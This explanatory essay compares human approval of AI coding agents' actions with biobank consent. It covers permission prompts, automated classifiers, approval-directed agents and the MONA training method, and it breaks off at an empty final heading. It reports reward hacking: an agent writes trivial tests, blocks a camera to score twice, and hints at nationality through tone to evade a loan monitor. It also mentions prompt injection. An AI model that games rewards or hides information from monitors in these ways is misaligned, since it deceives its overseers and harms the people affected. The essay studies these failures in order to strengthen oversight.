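# Human approval of AI actions with unforeseeable consequences, and what biobank consent shows about it

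## Approval, consent and the limits of foresight

Human approval is one of the main safeguards on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. Before the agent acts, a person, the approver, decides whether to allow the action, but often can't foresee its consequences. Medical research has faced a similar difficulty for decades with biobanks, which store human samples and health data for research, much of which has not yet been planned.

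A donor who joins UK Biobank, a large British store of this kind, reads seven statements on a touch screen at the assessment centre and marks "I agree" beside each. One statement, as printed in UK Biobank's *Consent* (2011), permits the storage and use of blood and urine "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". It names no study. Twenty years later, a scientist may design a study that uses the blood and relies on a technique that didn't exist when the donor signed. The donor can withdraw at any time, but UK Biobank cannot remove the donor's data from finished analyses.

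A user might ask a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, to make a booking system handle refunds. The agent proposes a sensible-looking plan of a dozen steps. One step renames a column in a database, and the user approves the plan with no idea which other programs read that column.

Researchers rely on the donor's consent as permission to study the blood. The user's approval is meant both to authorize the agent's changes and to keep bad ones from going through. It isn't obvious that a person's agreement can do either of these things when they can't foresee what will follow.

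### How people approve what AI agents do

The simplest form of approval is the permission prompt, a request to approve one action just before the agent takes it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In an example from Anthropic, a typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and four answers: yes, yes without asking again for similar commands, yes with a switch to automated review, and no. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer. Under the standard settings in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it works freely there and asks only before editing files elsewhere or using the network.

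Plan approval covers a whole sequence of steps before the agent carries them out. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, but it normally cannot edit the code until the user accepts the plan. The user can rewrite the plan before accepting it, and when accepting it also chooses whether to review each edit or leave the review to software.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reads the low figure as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. That is probably part of the explanation, but most prompts concern routine commands that users have no reason to refuse. Users can also reject a plan because it goes about the job the wrong way, so a high rejection rate doesn't necessarily show careful attention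 to danger.

A standing rule allows a class of actions in advance. Claude Code users create one when they choose the answer that stops further prompts for a command. The program saves the rule and applies it in every later session on the same project. The scope of a consent or approval is the set of acts it covers. The scope of a standing rule is easy to misjudge because the rule matches the text of a command, not its effects. For example, Devbox is a tool that launches other commands, so a rule that allows "devbox run" followed by anything also allows "devbox run rm -rf .", an instruction to delete the current folder.

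Very broad rules are common. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python".

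Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode by default, with a second AI model, the classifier, reviewing actions in place of the user. File reads and edits inside the working folder mostly go ahead without review. The classifier checks most of the rest and blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending sensitive data to outsiders. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

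OpenAI's counterpart, Auto-review, reduces how often users are asked to approve actions. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user without Auto-review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and refused 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of the 7 refused cases, which left 3 questions for a person to answer.

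Even an automated check has to determine what the user agreed to. The classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had authorized. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of changes, the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Under Anthropic's instructions to users, telling the agent "you can force-push" is therefore not enough. The user must also name the branch, and the permission then covers only that one push unless the user makes it standing.

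### Four kinds of consent

Bioethicists have argued about scope for much longer, and they have names for its main forms. The table draws on definitions for research on human samples from *‘It is an entrustment’* (Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues, 2017).

| Kind of consent | What the donor agrees to | What happens when someone proposes a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described study and no other | Researchers must ask the donor again |
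| Blanket | Any future use, without limits | The study goes ahead |
| Broad | Future, unspecified research within stated limits and under continuing oversight | An ethics committee or similar body checks the study; nobody asks the donor |
| Dynamic | Whatever the donor chooses over time, through a digital channel that stays open | The donor hears of the study and can decide case by case |

Broad and blanket consent can look alike to a donor, who signs once either way, but broad consent sets conditions on later research. *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples* gives one condition, that an independent ethics committee must review each future study. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* gives another, that every reuse must fall within the scope and aims that the biobank described at enrolment.

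United States research rules have recognized broad consent since 2019. Maloy and Bass (2020) explain in *Understanding Broad Consent* that the consent form must describe the types of research in enough detail for a reasonable person to agree to them. If donors won't be told about particular studies, the form must also warn them that they might have refused some of them.

Some people still defend blanket consent. *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, a study carried out in a Yoruba community in Nigeria, reports that 12 of 30 biomedical researchers found it acceptable. One remarked that once Nigerians give, they give. The standard objection is that blanket consent lets researchers use a sample in ways that conflict with the donor's deepest values.

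Biobanks moved away from specific consent mainly because it rules out research that nobody foresaw at the time of signing, and biobanks exist largely to serve such research. Going back to donors for each study is also often impractical, because they may have moved or the biobank may have lost their contact details. Tindana and colleagues report a further argument, that strict informed consent would burden participants, particularly in poorer countries, and could undermine important research. Critics answer that broad consent protects people less, and is just a pragmatic way to get research done without telling donors the risks of studies that don't exist yet. The critics have a point, because convenience alone doesn't justify the change.

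Consent to the actions of AI agents varies in scope in the same way. A user who approves a single permission prompt gives specific consent. A user who starts Claude Code's bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and checks, gives something close to blanket consent. Approving a plan and leaving the steps to the classifier is closer to broad consent, because the user agrees once and the classifier decides whether each later action is within bounds. Instructions that a user adds along the way, such as "wait until I review before deploying", roughly correspond to dynamic consent. The classifier enforces these until the user lifts them, though it can lose one if the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message.

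### Why approvers can't see what will follow

The user with the booking system may lack the expertise to know what renaming a database column does. Everything relevant is on the screen, and a colleague who knew databases would spot the trouble at once. Trębacz and colleagues give lack of expertise, alongside fatigue, as a reason why users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. More information helps such a user only if it comes as an explanation they can follow, and another page of technical detail would probably make things worse. An explanation can tell the user that a command deletes unsaved work, but it can't give them an experienced engineer's sense of whether a design will hold up, so sometimes it is better to have a different person approve the action.

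Expertise doesn't help when the relevant facts are hidden or scattered. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An expert who looked only at the command couldn't have told whether the job belonged to someone else. Agents also mistake shared resources for ones set aside for testing.

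In these cases the missing fact exists and somebody can look it up, so more information can solve the problem. Claude Code already does this in a limited way. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it checks whether there is any and shows the classifier the result. But it is hard to know which fact to look up, and sometimes a person has hidden it on purpose, as when an attacker plants instructions in a web page to hijack an agent that reads it.

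The UK Biobank donor faces a different problem, which is that nobody can yet know what research the donation will be used for. *Consent and its discontents* quotes the biobank's ethics framework as conceding that "it will be impossible to anticipate all future research uses". No expert or file can supply the answer, because the people who will decide those uses haven't yet made their choices. AI agents create the same problem on a smaller scale within an afternoon, since what an agent does at step nine of a plan may depend on a customer's reply at step eight.

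More information at the moment of signing cannot remove that kind of ignorance. Describing the permitted types of research usefully narrows what might happen, but the particular study remains unknown. The remaining options are to settle in advance who will decide, or to ask the person again when uses, risks or circumstances have changed, which bioethicists call re-consent. *The research relationship* points out that it can be unclear when a change is big enough to require re-consent.

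A longer consent form or plan therefore helps with some failures of foresight much more than others. If a plan fails to mention that another program reads the database column, adding a line fixes the problem. But extra pages in a consent form do little to inform a donor about a study that no one has thought of yet, and they give the donor more to read.

### Normative weight and safety weight

An approval can have normative weight, safety weight, or both. Its normative weight is its power to make an act permissible or to shift responsibility for it. Its safety weight is how much requiring approval lowers the chance of harm.

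How much an approval requirement adds to safety depends heavily on the catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that the approver refuses. If 10 in every 1,000 actions an agent proposes are harmful and the approver refuses 4 of them, the catch rate is 40%. The requirement then prevents 4 harmful actions per 1,000 proposed, provided the agent doesn't reach the same result by another route. An approver who says yes to everything prevents none, however well informed they are. The requirement also has to be in force, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, where hardly any action waits for human approval.

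Normative weight doesn't depend on any such rate. If staff at UK Biobank took and stored a person's blood without permission, they would wrong that person even if no harm ever came of it. The donor's signature makes it permissible, provided that consent to unknown research is valid, which some philosophers deny. Yet the signature has hardly any safety weight. It does nothing to prevent a leak of the donor's health records, a risk that depends on the biobank's security and on who is given access. Requiring signatures could still prevent some harm if people at special risk declined to take part, but none of the seven statements on the form would help them recognise that they are at risk. The philosopher Heather Widdows, whom *Consent and its discontents* cites, argued that UK Biobank's broad consent would work only if the safeguards around it were effective.

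The classifier in auto mode is the reverse case. In Anthropic's own test it stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so requiring its approval makes harm less likely, but that approval doesn't give anyone permission. Anthropic built it to check whether the user has already given permission, and to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If the classifier wrongly lets an agent delete a colleague's job, the colleague has the same complaint as if there had been no check, and the classifier can't be held responsible.

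Users may give the classifier authority by working in auto mode. That authority would then come from a single earlier act, which would have to cover every later command the classifier allows. This is a weak basis for so much authority, because auto mode is now the default and many of its users will never have chosen it.

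## The view that approval requires understanding

On a stricter view, people authorize only what they understand, so even a user who deliberately chose auto mode would have authorized little. The user who approved the booking plan without knowing what the column did would not have permitted what followed, and the donor who agreed to health-related research would not have permitted a study that nobody had yet thought of. The view starts from an ordinary idea about what consent does, although its conclusions sound extreme.

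### Consent as a waiver

People have claims over their bodies, belongings and private information, and everyone else has a duty to leave these alone. Consent releases somebody from that duty, as Healey (2022) explains in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, the philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich (2018) define an act as valid consent to something if and only if the person waives a right against that thing by doing it. A patient who lets a doctor draw blood permits this doctor to put a needle in this arm, but does not permit the doctor to hug them or anyone else to use the needle.

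The donor has a claim against the researchers who would handle the blood and the records. The user's claim concerns files, and it is against the people and companies behind the agent, since a program probably can't owe anybody anything.

A waiver removes only the duties owed to the person who gives it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, points out that you can't consent to someone borrowing a car that isn't yours. So the user's approval of the booking plan doesn't waive the claims of a colleague whose program stops working, however well the user understands the plan.

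An example from Millum and Bromwich shows why a waiver might require some understanding. A woman asks her partner for a kiss. He thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough and says yes, so he has not agreed to anything. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, finds two arguments behind this verdict. The first is that people consent on purpose, and nobody can deliberately permit an act with no idea which act it is. The second is that a yes has to apply to a particular act, and what the speaker had in mind seems to determine which one. Both arguments apply to permission prompts, so a user who mistakes one for a progress message and presses "yes" to clear the screen has not permitted anything.

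But these arguments demand only a rudimentary grasp of the act. The strict view needs a reason why that isn't enough.

### Agreeing to an act and agreeing to its effects

*Some limits of informed consent* (2003), by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, treats consent as a propositional attitude, a state of mind directed at some description of the world, like believing or hoping. Such attitudes are opaque, meaning that they don't automatically carry over from one description to another. For example, a person can hope for rain without hoping for the flood it brings.

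A person can consent to one thing without consenting to what it logically entails, if they haven't noticed the entailment. They can also consent to an act without consenting to its effects, even when others know those effects well.

O'Neill illustrates this with the scandal at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. Some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. O'Neill held that, as a point of logic, the parents were right, even though organs consist of tissue and the parents had in one sense agreed to both.

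Suppose a donor signs a form agreeing to health-related research on her blood. The form's wording covers a study of inherited addiction risk, but if she never thought of such a study, she hasn't consented to it under that description. If the study then leads an insurer to charge her brother more, she hasn't consented to that effect either, even if a geneticist could have predicted it.

The booking plan has the same two gaps. One step deletes all test bookings, including some that a colleague entered this morning for a demonstration. Deleting all test bookings entails deleting the colleague's, but the user agreed to the step without having those in mind. Another step renames the column, which makes the nightly invoice run fail. The user did not agree to that failure, just as the donor did not agree to her brother's higher premium.

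In an earlier paper, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), O'Neill concluded that people give informed consent to rather little, so consent can justify rather little. She also rejected the usual reply that people give implied consent to the rest. Someone who doesn't object may not have noticed what was going on, or may be afraid of the consequences of objecting. By the same reasoning, a company can't claim that a user agreed to an AI's action merely because it scrolled past and the user didn't stop it.

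It's less clear that opacity fully establishes the strict view. Opacity is a fact about people's minds, while a waiver changes what other people may do, so someone can waive a right against an outcome they didn't have in mind. A patient who has never heard that needles leave bruises hasn't consented to a bruise, yet it would be odd to say that the nurse violated his rights by causing one.

O'Neill also didn't want people to consent to ever more detail. She called fully specific consent an illusion, because more detail can always be added to a description, and she warned that complex forms encourage people to tick boxes. She thought consent should give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. That takes a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. She even accepted generic consent for research on anonymized data,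 given proper safeguards. Her argument is strong against treating consent as covering more than the person agreed to, but it doesn't show that the person must foresee everything.

### What people must understand and what others must tell them

Millum and Bromwich specify more exactly how much understanding consent requires. They argue that a person gives valid consent only if they understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. The last condition requires the person and the party receiving consent to share an understanding of what that party will be allowed to do.

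They test this with the case of Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor put a needle in his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures an ordinary syringe, but the doctor uses a gun needle, which is so wide that Vincent would have refused had he known. If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he permitted the gun needle even though he didn't expect it. If he took it to mean an ordinary syringe while the doctor meant a gun needle, he and the doctor failed to communicate and he permitted nothing.

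Consent to a kind of thing can therefore cover examples that the person never pictured, which somewhat weakens the opacity argument. The Alder Hey parents probably still have a valid complaint, because in ordinary conversation "tissue" suggests a small sample. But a donor who understands "health-related research" as an open category has, on this account, permitted the addiction study. The booking plan depends largely on how the user understood "test bookings". If both sides took this to mean old leftovers, the permission doesn't cover the colleague's new entries.

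Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, argue that a person doesn't have to understand the risks to give valid consent. They defend this with two cases involving a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows only about A and B. She tells the participant about both and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the second, she also knows about C but keeps quiet about it. The participant understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second.

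The difference must then lie in what the researcher did. She held back C, and so took control of a decision that belonged to the participant. The duty to disclose therefore has its own basis, and it covers more than the participant has to understand. The researcher must tell him anything she knows that she has reason to think relevant to his decision and judges he would reasonably expect to hear. She fails in this duty if she hides a risk, even to spare him worry, or if she explains the risks in jargon she can expect him not to follow.

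The same distinction applies to agents. If the agent opened the invoicing program while preparing its plan, found the column there, and left this out of the plan, the user's approval resembles consent to the drug with the hidden risk. If the agent never opened the program, the approval is probably still valid, though somebody may have failed in a different duty. Millum and Bromwich similarly say that a participant's consent can be valid even if the researcher hasn't kept up with her field and ought to have known more. It's debatable whether an agent "knows" anything in the sense they need, but a log of the files it opened would often distinguish the two cases.

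One objection is that this makes it too easy to give valid consent. Millum and Bromwich raise it themselves with the example of Billy, who has epilepsy and is joining an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window while the doctor talks and barely skims the form. But he realizes that surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may well be valid. Millum and Bromwich agree that enrolling him would still be wrong, because it would violate a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise.

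Dougherty thinks that some ignorance invalidates the consent itself. In his example, a refugee is trapped in a shelter after mortar fire. A medic has three options: pull the refugee out, with a 50% risk of paralysis; wait for engineers, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee; or prop up the structure with a beam, which will crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, and the medic can convey only the first option through gestures. The refugee gives a thumbs-up.

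The refugee knows what the medic is proposing to do, and the medic has withheld nothing that gestures could convey, so Millum and Bromwich's requirements seem to be satisfied. But the thumbs-up surely can't justify a 50% risk of paralysis when the refugee doesn't know there is a risk or an alternative. Dougherty concludes that the medic must act in the refugee's best interests, as if the refugee were unconscious. On this account, valid consent requires knowing the major risks and benefits and the alternatives, whether or not anyone can explain them.

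This is the best argument for the view that approval requires understanding. Millum and Bromwich could answer that the medic's duty of care explains the case, as it does with Billy. The two sides would then differ mainly over whether the refugee could complain afterwards of a violated right or of a failure of care. Neither would let the medic rely on the thumbs-up alone, and both accept consent with some gaps in understanding when little is at stake.

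Dougherty adds that a refusal might count even when an approval doesn't, since refusing takes less understanding than permitting. A user who can't follow a plan can therefore still stop it, and the user's confusion is no reason to discount the refusal.

### Flawed consent that still has some force

Consent that fails to waive a right can still make a difference. Millum and Bromwich discuss a case from Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer in which a woman is asked for her lawn blower but hears "lawn mower". She says yes, though she wouldn't have lent the blower. The borrower takes the blower in good faith and does nothing wrong. But if he had asked to keep it, she would have grounds to ask for it back, which she would lack if her consent had been valid. Similarly, a user who approved a plan they had misread might be entitled to have the changes undone, even if nobody was to blame for making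 them.

Renzo argues that some defective consent still waives the claim. In one case, a father watches on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. He doesn't want his son to become a thief, so he silently consents. Renzo thinks that because of this consent the son doesn't steal the money, but that the son may still owe an apology, amends or at least an explanation, because he would have taken it whatever his father wanted. Philosophers who think consent must be communicated would deny that the father consented.

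The defect here is that the son isn't responding to his father's will, which has nothing to do with what the father knows. The closest parallel is a user who sees that an agent will rename the column whatever the answer, and says yes to avoid a fuss. The user may have given up one complaint, but the people who built the agent still have to explain why it would ignore a no. On Renzo's view, approving the change afterwards wouldn't give up even that complaint, because nobody can consent to what has already happened.

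Renzo's idea could be extended to people who approve a plan they poorly understand. They might lose the right to complain that the agent acted without permission, but still be owed an explanation of what went wrong. That seems reasonable for small matters, but it would be a terrible thing to tell the refugee.

### Agreeing to a gamble

People often knowingly agree to things whose consequences they can't foresee. Volunteers take experimental drugs with effects nobody knows, since the purpose of the trial is to find out. If valid consent required knowing every risk, nobody could consent to join a trial. A defensible version of the strict view has to allow for this, which leaves the question of how much a person must know about a gamble to accept it.

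In Dougherty's example, Taylor asks Cameron for permission to do something as a surprise, and Cameron agrees. This looks like real consent, though Cameron doesn't know what Taylor will do. But if Taylor then punches Cameron, Cameron can fairly say that the agreement didn't cover this. Dougherty tentatively suggests that Cameron had a broad class of acts in mind and consented to any act in that class.

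Accepting an unknown risk seems harder than accepting a known one. A novice diver who doesn't know that pressure rises with depth can't be said to have accepted its dangers. Dougherty replies that people can know that bad outcomes are possible, and roughly how likely and how bad they are, without knowing what they are. That can be enough for them to take responsibility for their ignorance of the rest.

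A person approving an action needs some idea of the range of outcomes. For biobanks, *Biobanks and the right to control* reports the argument that a single consent can be informed if donors are told the types of researcher and research use, and the likely types of risk and burden. The person also needs to know roughly how bad the worst case is, since a gamble that usually does no harm may occasionally end in disaster, and who is protected if it goes badly. A donor's genetic data also reveal things about relatives who did not consent, and a user's plan can break a colleague's work. Neither the donor nor the user can accept those losses on someone else's behalf.

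"I accept whatever happens" is usually less sweeping than it sounds, because the context sets limits. A user who tells an agent to do whatever it takes to get refunds working has permitted some ugly changes to the booking code, but not sending real money to strangers as a test. If the context sets no limits, the statement is too vague to be binding. Dougherty notes that the requirement to understand would be vacuous if it were enough to understand an act as "a surprise". A reasonable test is whether both parties could name something the approval doesn't cover.

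Even approval with clear limits can be invalid if the person has no idea how much they could lose. Someone who turns on bypass mode without realizing that the agent can delete the firm's only customer database has not really accepted that risk.

Hofmann (2009), in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, argues that biobank donors are in a similar position. The main risk to them comes from information, and nobody knows what future research will reveal or who will want the information. Investigators identified the murderer of Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh using material from a biobank that held samples for diagnosing an inherited disease. UK Biobank's ethics council said it would refuse to give biological information to the police but would comply with a court order.

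If the size of the risk is unknown, donors can't meet even Dougherty's modest condition. Hofmann has a point, but he probably overstates it. Donors can know that the physical risk is slight and that the worst outcome is the exposure of their health and genetic information. This lets them roughly estimate the size of the risk, though the estimate gets less reliable as people find new uses for such information.

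Developers can often limit the worst case before an AI agent asks for approval. For example, if the agent works on a copy of a database, the user can know how bad things might get without knowing what the agent will do. They can also try to train agents to propose only steps that their approvers can judge.

### The case for specific consent

Some critics of biobanks have concluded that only specific consent is informed. Marantz, in *Conditions for informed broad consent*, quotes an influential 2004 paper by Árnason, who held that the term informed consent "should only be used about specified research". On this view, participants must know the aims and methods of a particular proposal, which gives them something definite to assess. A donor who would gladly help cancer research might object to a study of intelligence, but she cannot say so on a form that mentions only health.

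Hofmann agrees that broad consent isn't valid consent, because donors can't understand what they are agreeing to. He thinks calling it consent makes research look more legitimate than it is. He mainly argues against Hansson and colleagues, who defended broad consent on the grounds that it respects autonomy. They said adults should be free to give it, provided that the biobank handles their information safely, lets them withdraw, and gets an ethics board's approval for new studies.

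Hofmann answers that this confuses autonomy with liberty, since people can be free to sign away a choice without understanding it. He also doubts the safeguards. The right to withdraw does little to protect people who don't know they are enrolled, or whose data have spread to many laboratories. In Norway, a regional ethics committee approved a diabetes study of newborns that turned out to breach the rules on genetic testing.

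He is especially scathing about a further proposal from Hansson and colleagues, that researchers could use samples given for cancer research in other studies because the donors hadn't refused. If someone agrees to give £900 to cancer research, he asks, may the charity take £9,000 because the donor clearly supports the cause? This is a good objection to stretching consent beyond its terms, but it doesn't apply when a donor agreed to the wider use from the start.

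The usual reply to the critics is that requiring specific consent would rule out a great deal of valuable research, which is why biobanks moved away from it. D'Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann (2015), in *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, add that dead donors can't consent again and that studies lose scientific value as people drop out. These practical problems may seem irrelevant to whether a person has really consented.

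Dougherty's account gives a reason to think that the benefits of research are relevant to what valid consent requires. Rights protect people from each other, and consent lets them relax that protection to do worthwhile things together. The standard for valid consent should therefore be high enough to protect people without preventing those worthwhile things. Ruling out low-risk research that donors want to support counts against a standard. Hofmann would reply that researchers have made serious mistakes by putting benefits first, and that nobody can know in advance that the risks are low. This reply limits the argument, which gives broad consent much better support for a study of stored blood and blood pressure than for one that might expose a donor's family.

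Specific consent also gives people less understanding than its defenders suggest, even though it defines what they are agreeing to. A donor who knows a study's aims and methods knows what the researchers intend, but not what they will find or who will use the results. A permission prompt that shows the exact command is about as specific as a request can be, but a novice may learn less from it than from a plain sentence describing what the command does.

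Hofmann would let people authorize biobank research on limited knowledge, provided that a third party assesses it and they can withdraw. Defenders of broad consent, such as the philosopher Mark Sheehan, keep the word "consent" and hold that donors can consent to a system for making decisions. The two forms might look almost identical, but a biobank that called the signature an authorization would find it harder to answer a donor's complaint about a particular study by saying that she had agreed to that study.

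## Training an AI to take only steps its approver can judge

When approvers don't understand a proposed step, they are usually expected to read more, ask more or refuse. Developers can also try to train the agent so that it is rewarded for a step only if the approver can see why the step is good. The approver then needs less skill at following strange plans, because training gives the agent no reason to make them.

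### Approval-directed agents

The computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2014 as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes a hypothetical person, Hugh, who oversees an agent, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

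In chess, this means Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. An action has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Christiano argues that such an agent could still be useful, because Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself. Arthur makes each choice in a fraction of a second by predicting what Hugh would say if he had hours to consider it, with computers and assistants to help him. Hugh can also judge very small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, and many sensible small judgements could add up to better chess than Hugh plays.

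Christiano also liked how such a system fails. An AI with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a motive to hide the problem. But if Hugh rates actions superficially, Arthur does half-hearted work, and somebody soon notices. This seems too optimistic about careless approvers. Christiano points out that Hugh may rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and an agent built to maximize his ratings might find exactly those actions. His remedy is to build the agent's internal reasoning out of steps that Hugh would also approve, so that it never searches for his mistakes. He thought the most important question to pursue next was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way.

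Ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives a rating of 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh needs to rate a fatal crossing far lower than needless caution. A yes-or-no permission prompt can't convey that difference.

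Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that saves human effort by consulting a person on perhaps one decision in 100,000. Otherwise, it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. If it predicts well, any failure is either a rare prediction error or a mistake the person would have made too.

This could give predicted approval a lot of safety weight, but it adds little normative weight. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later version of the proposal, relies on what the operator would think "upon reflection", which is even further from anything the operator has said. If Arthur has permission to act, it is probably because Hugh decided earlier to let Arthur rely on predictions.

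### How MONA credits a step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and tested it at Google DeepMind. MONA modifies reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high ones.

The method targets reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps that earn the high reward only in combination. These are particularly hard to catch, because an early step can look harmless while it undermines the checks on later ones.

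Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here rᵢ is the reward for step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Training favours the step with the highest expected total. MONA drops everything after the first term and puts a forecast in its place:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the approver's estimate of how much step i improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. Later steps earn their own rewards, but those rewards don't count toward step i. The agent can still learn long plans, provided the approver saw how each step would help.

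An approver in MONA gives scores during training instead of approving or rejecting real actions beforehand. The approver may be a person, a team or another AI model.

Suppose developers are training an agent to add refunds to a booking system, and its final score is the share of automated tests that pass. In step A, the agent writes a refund function in the usual way. In step B, it moves a settings file, which looks pointless. Neither step earns an immediate reward, and the discount factor γ is 1.

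| Step | Approver's forecast | Final score | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: write the function | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B: move the file | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training selects B and MONA selects A. Moving the file may make the testing program skip the difficult tests. In that case the refunds don't work at all, B is really worth 0, and MONA has gained 0.6 by avoiding it. Or the file may have contained outdated currency settings that were breaking the refunds, and moving it was a clever repair. In that case B is worth 1.0 and MONA has lost 0.4. B's final score is 1.0 either way, so the developers can't use it to tell which case they have.

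If these are the only two possibilities, MONA does better on average when the chance of a trick is above 40%. If moving the file also caused customers to receive their refunds twice, and this made B worth −10, the threshold would fall to about 4%. The case for MONA is therefore strongest where a strange step could do serious damage, even if most strange steps are fine.

The approver in this example also overrates step A, forecasting a score of 0.8 when the actual score is 0.6. Ordinary training would correct that error from experience, but MONA would not.

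Farquhar and colleagues prove that under ordinary training an agent can gain by influencing any later state or reward, whereas under MONA it can gain only by influencing the present state, the present reward and the approval. This doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A step the approver likes may happen to set up a hack, and an agent may pursue hacks because of a disposition it acquired elsewhere in its training.

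The MONA paper also proves that the method finds the best possible strategy if the approver's forecasts match a perfect planner's. If the forecasts correctly reflect how well an expert would do from each point onward, the agent does at least as well as the expert. So an agent trained this way can surpass the people it learns from, though the approver's limited foresight holds it back.

### Three tests of MONA

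Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments in which several steps together could produce a hack. In the two that used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards. They differed only in whether rewards for the second step were also credited to the first.

In the coding environment, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was often writing one trivial test ten times. Asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Over ten runs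 of each method, the MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests each wrote for itself, but higher on good tests the researchers had held back.

The loan environment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored -1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

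The MONA agent reached roughly that limit. The ordinary agent went well beyond it, and the monitor detected almost nothing wrong. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary praised her low debt-to-income ratio when the application listed her as Welsh, but warned that she had "very little disposable income" when only her nationality was changed to English. Across five runs, switching the nationality label greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's unchanged.

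In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the penalty may not have taught the agent to hide it. An approver who reads a neutral-looking summary therefore can't assume that the agent has nothing to hide just because nobody punished it for being open.

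The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees this happen. Each box pushed into the hole earns a reward, so an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box to keep the episode from ending. Ordinary training produced this trick, but MONA did not. The researchers also applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned this. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives rather than merely keeping it from discovering the trick.

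The researchers designed all three environments to reward misbehavior, and the language model never had to plan more than two steps. The results show convincingly that the mechanism works, but they can't establish how often it would matter in real work. A test in another environment, where two agents bid in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent.

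### Where the approver's forecast comes from

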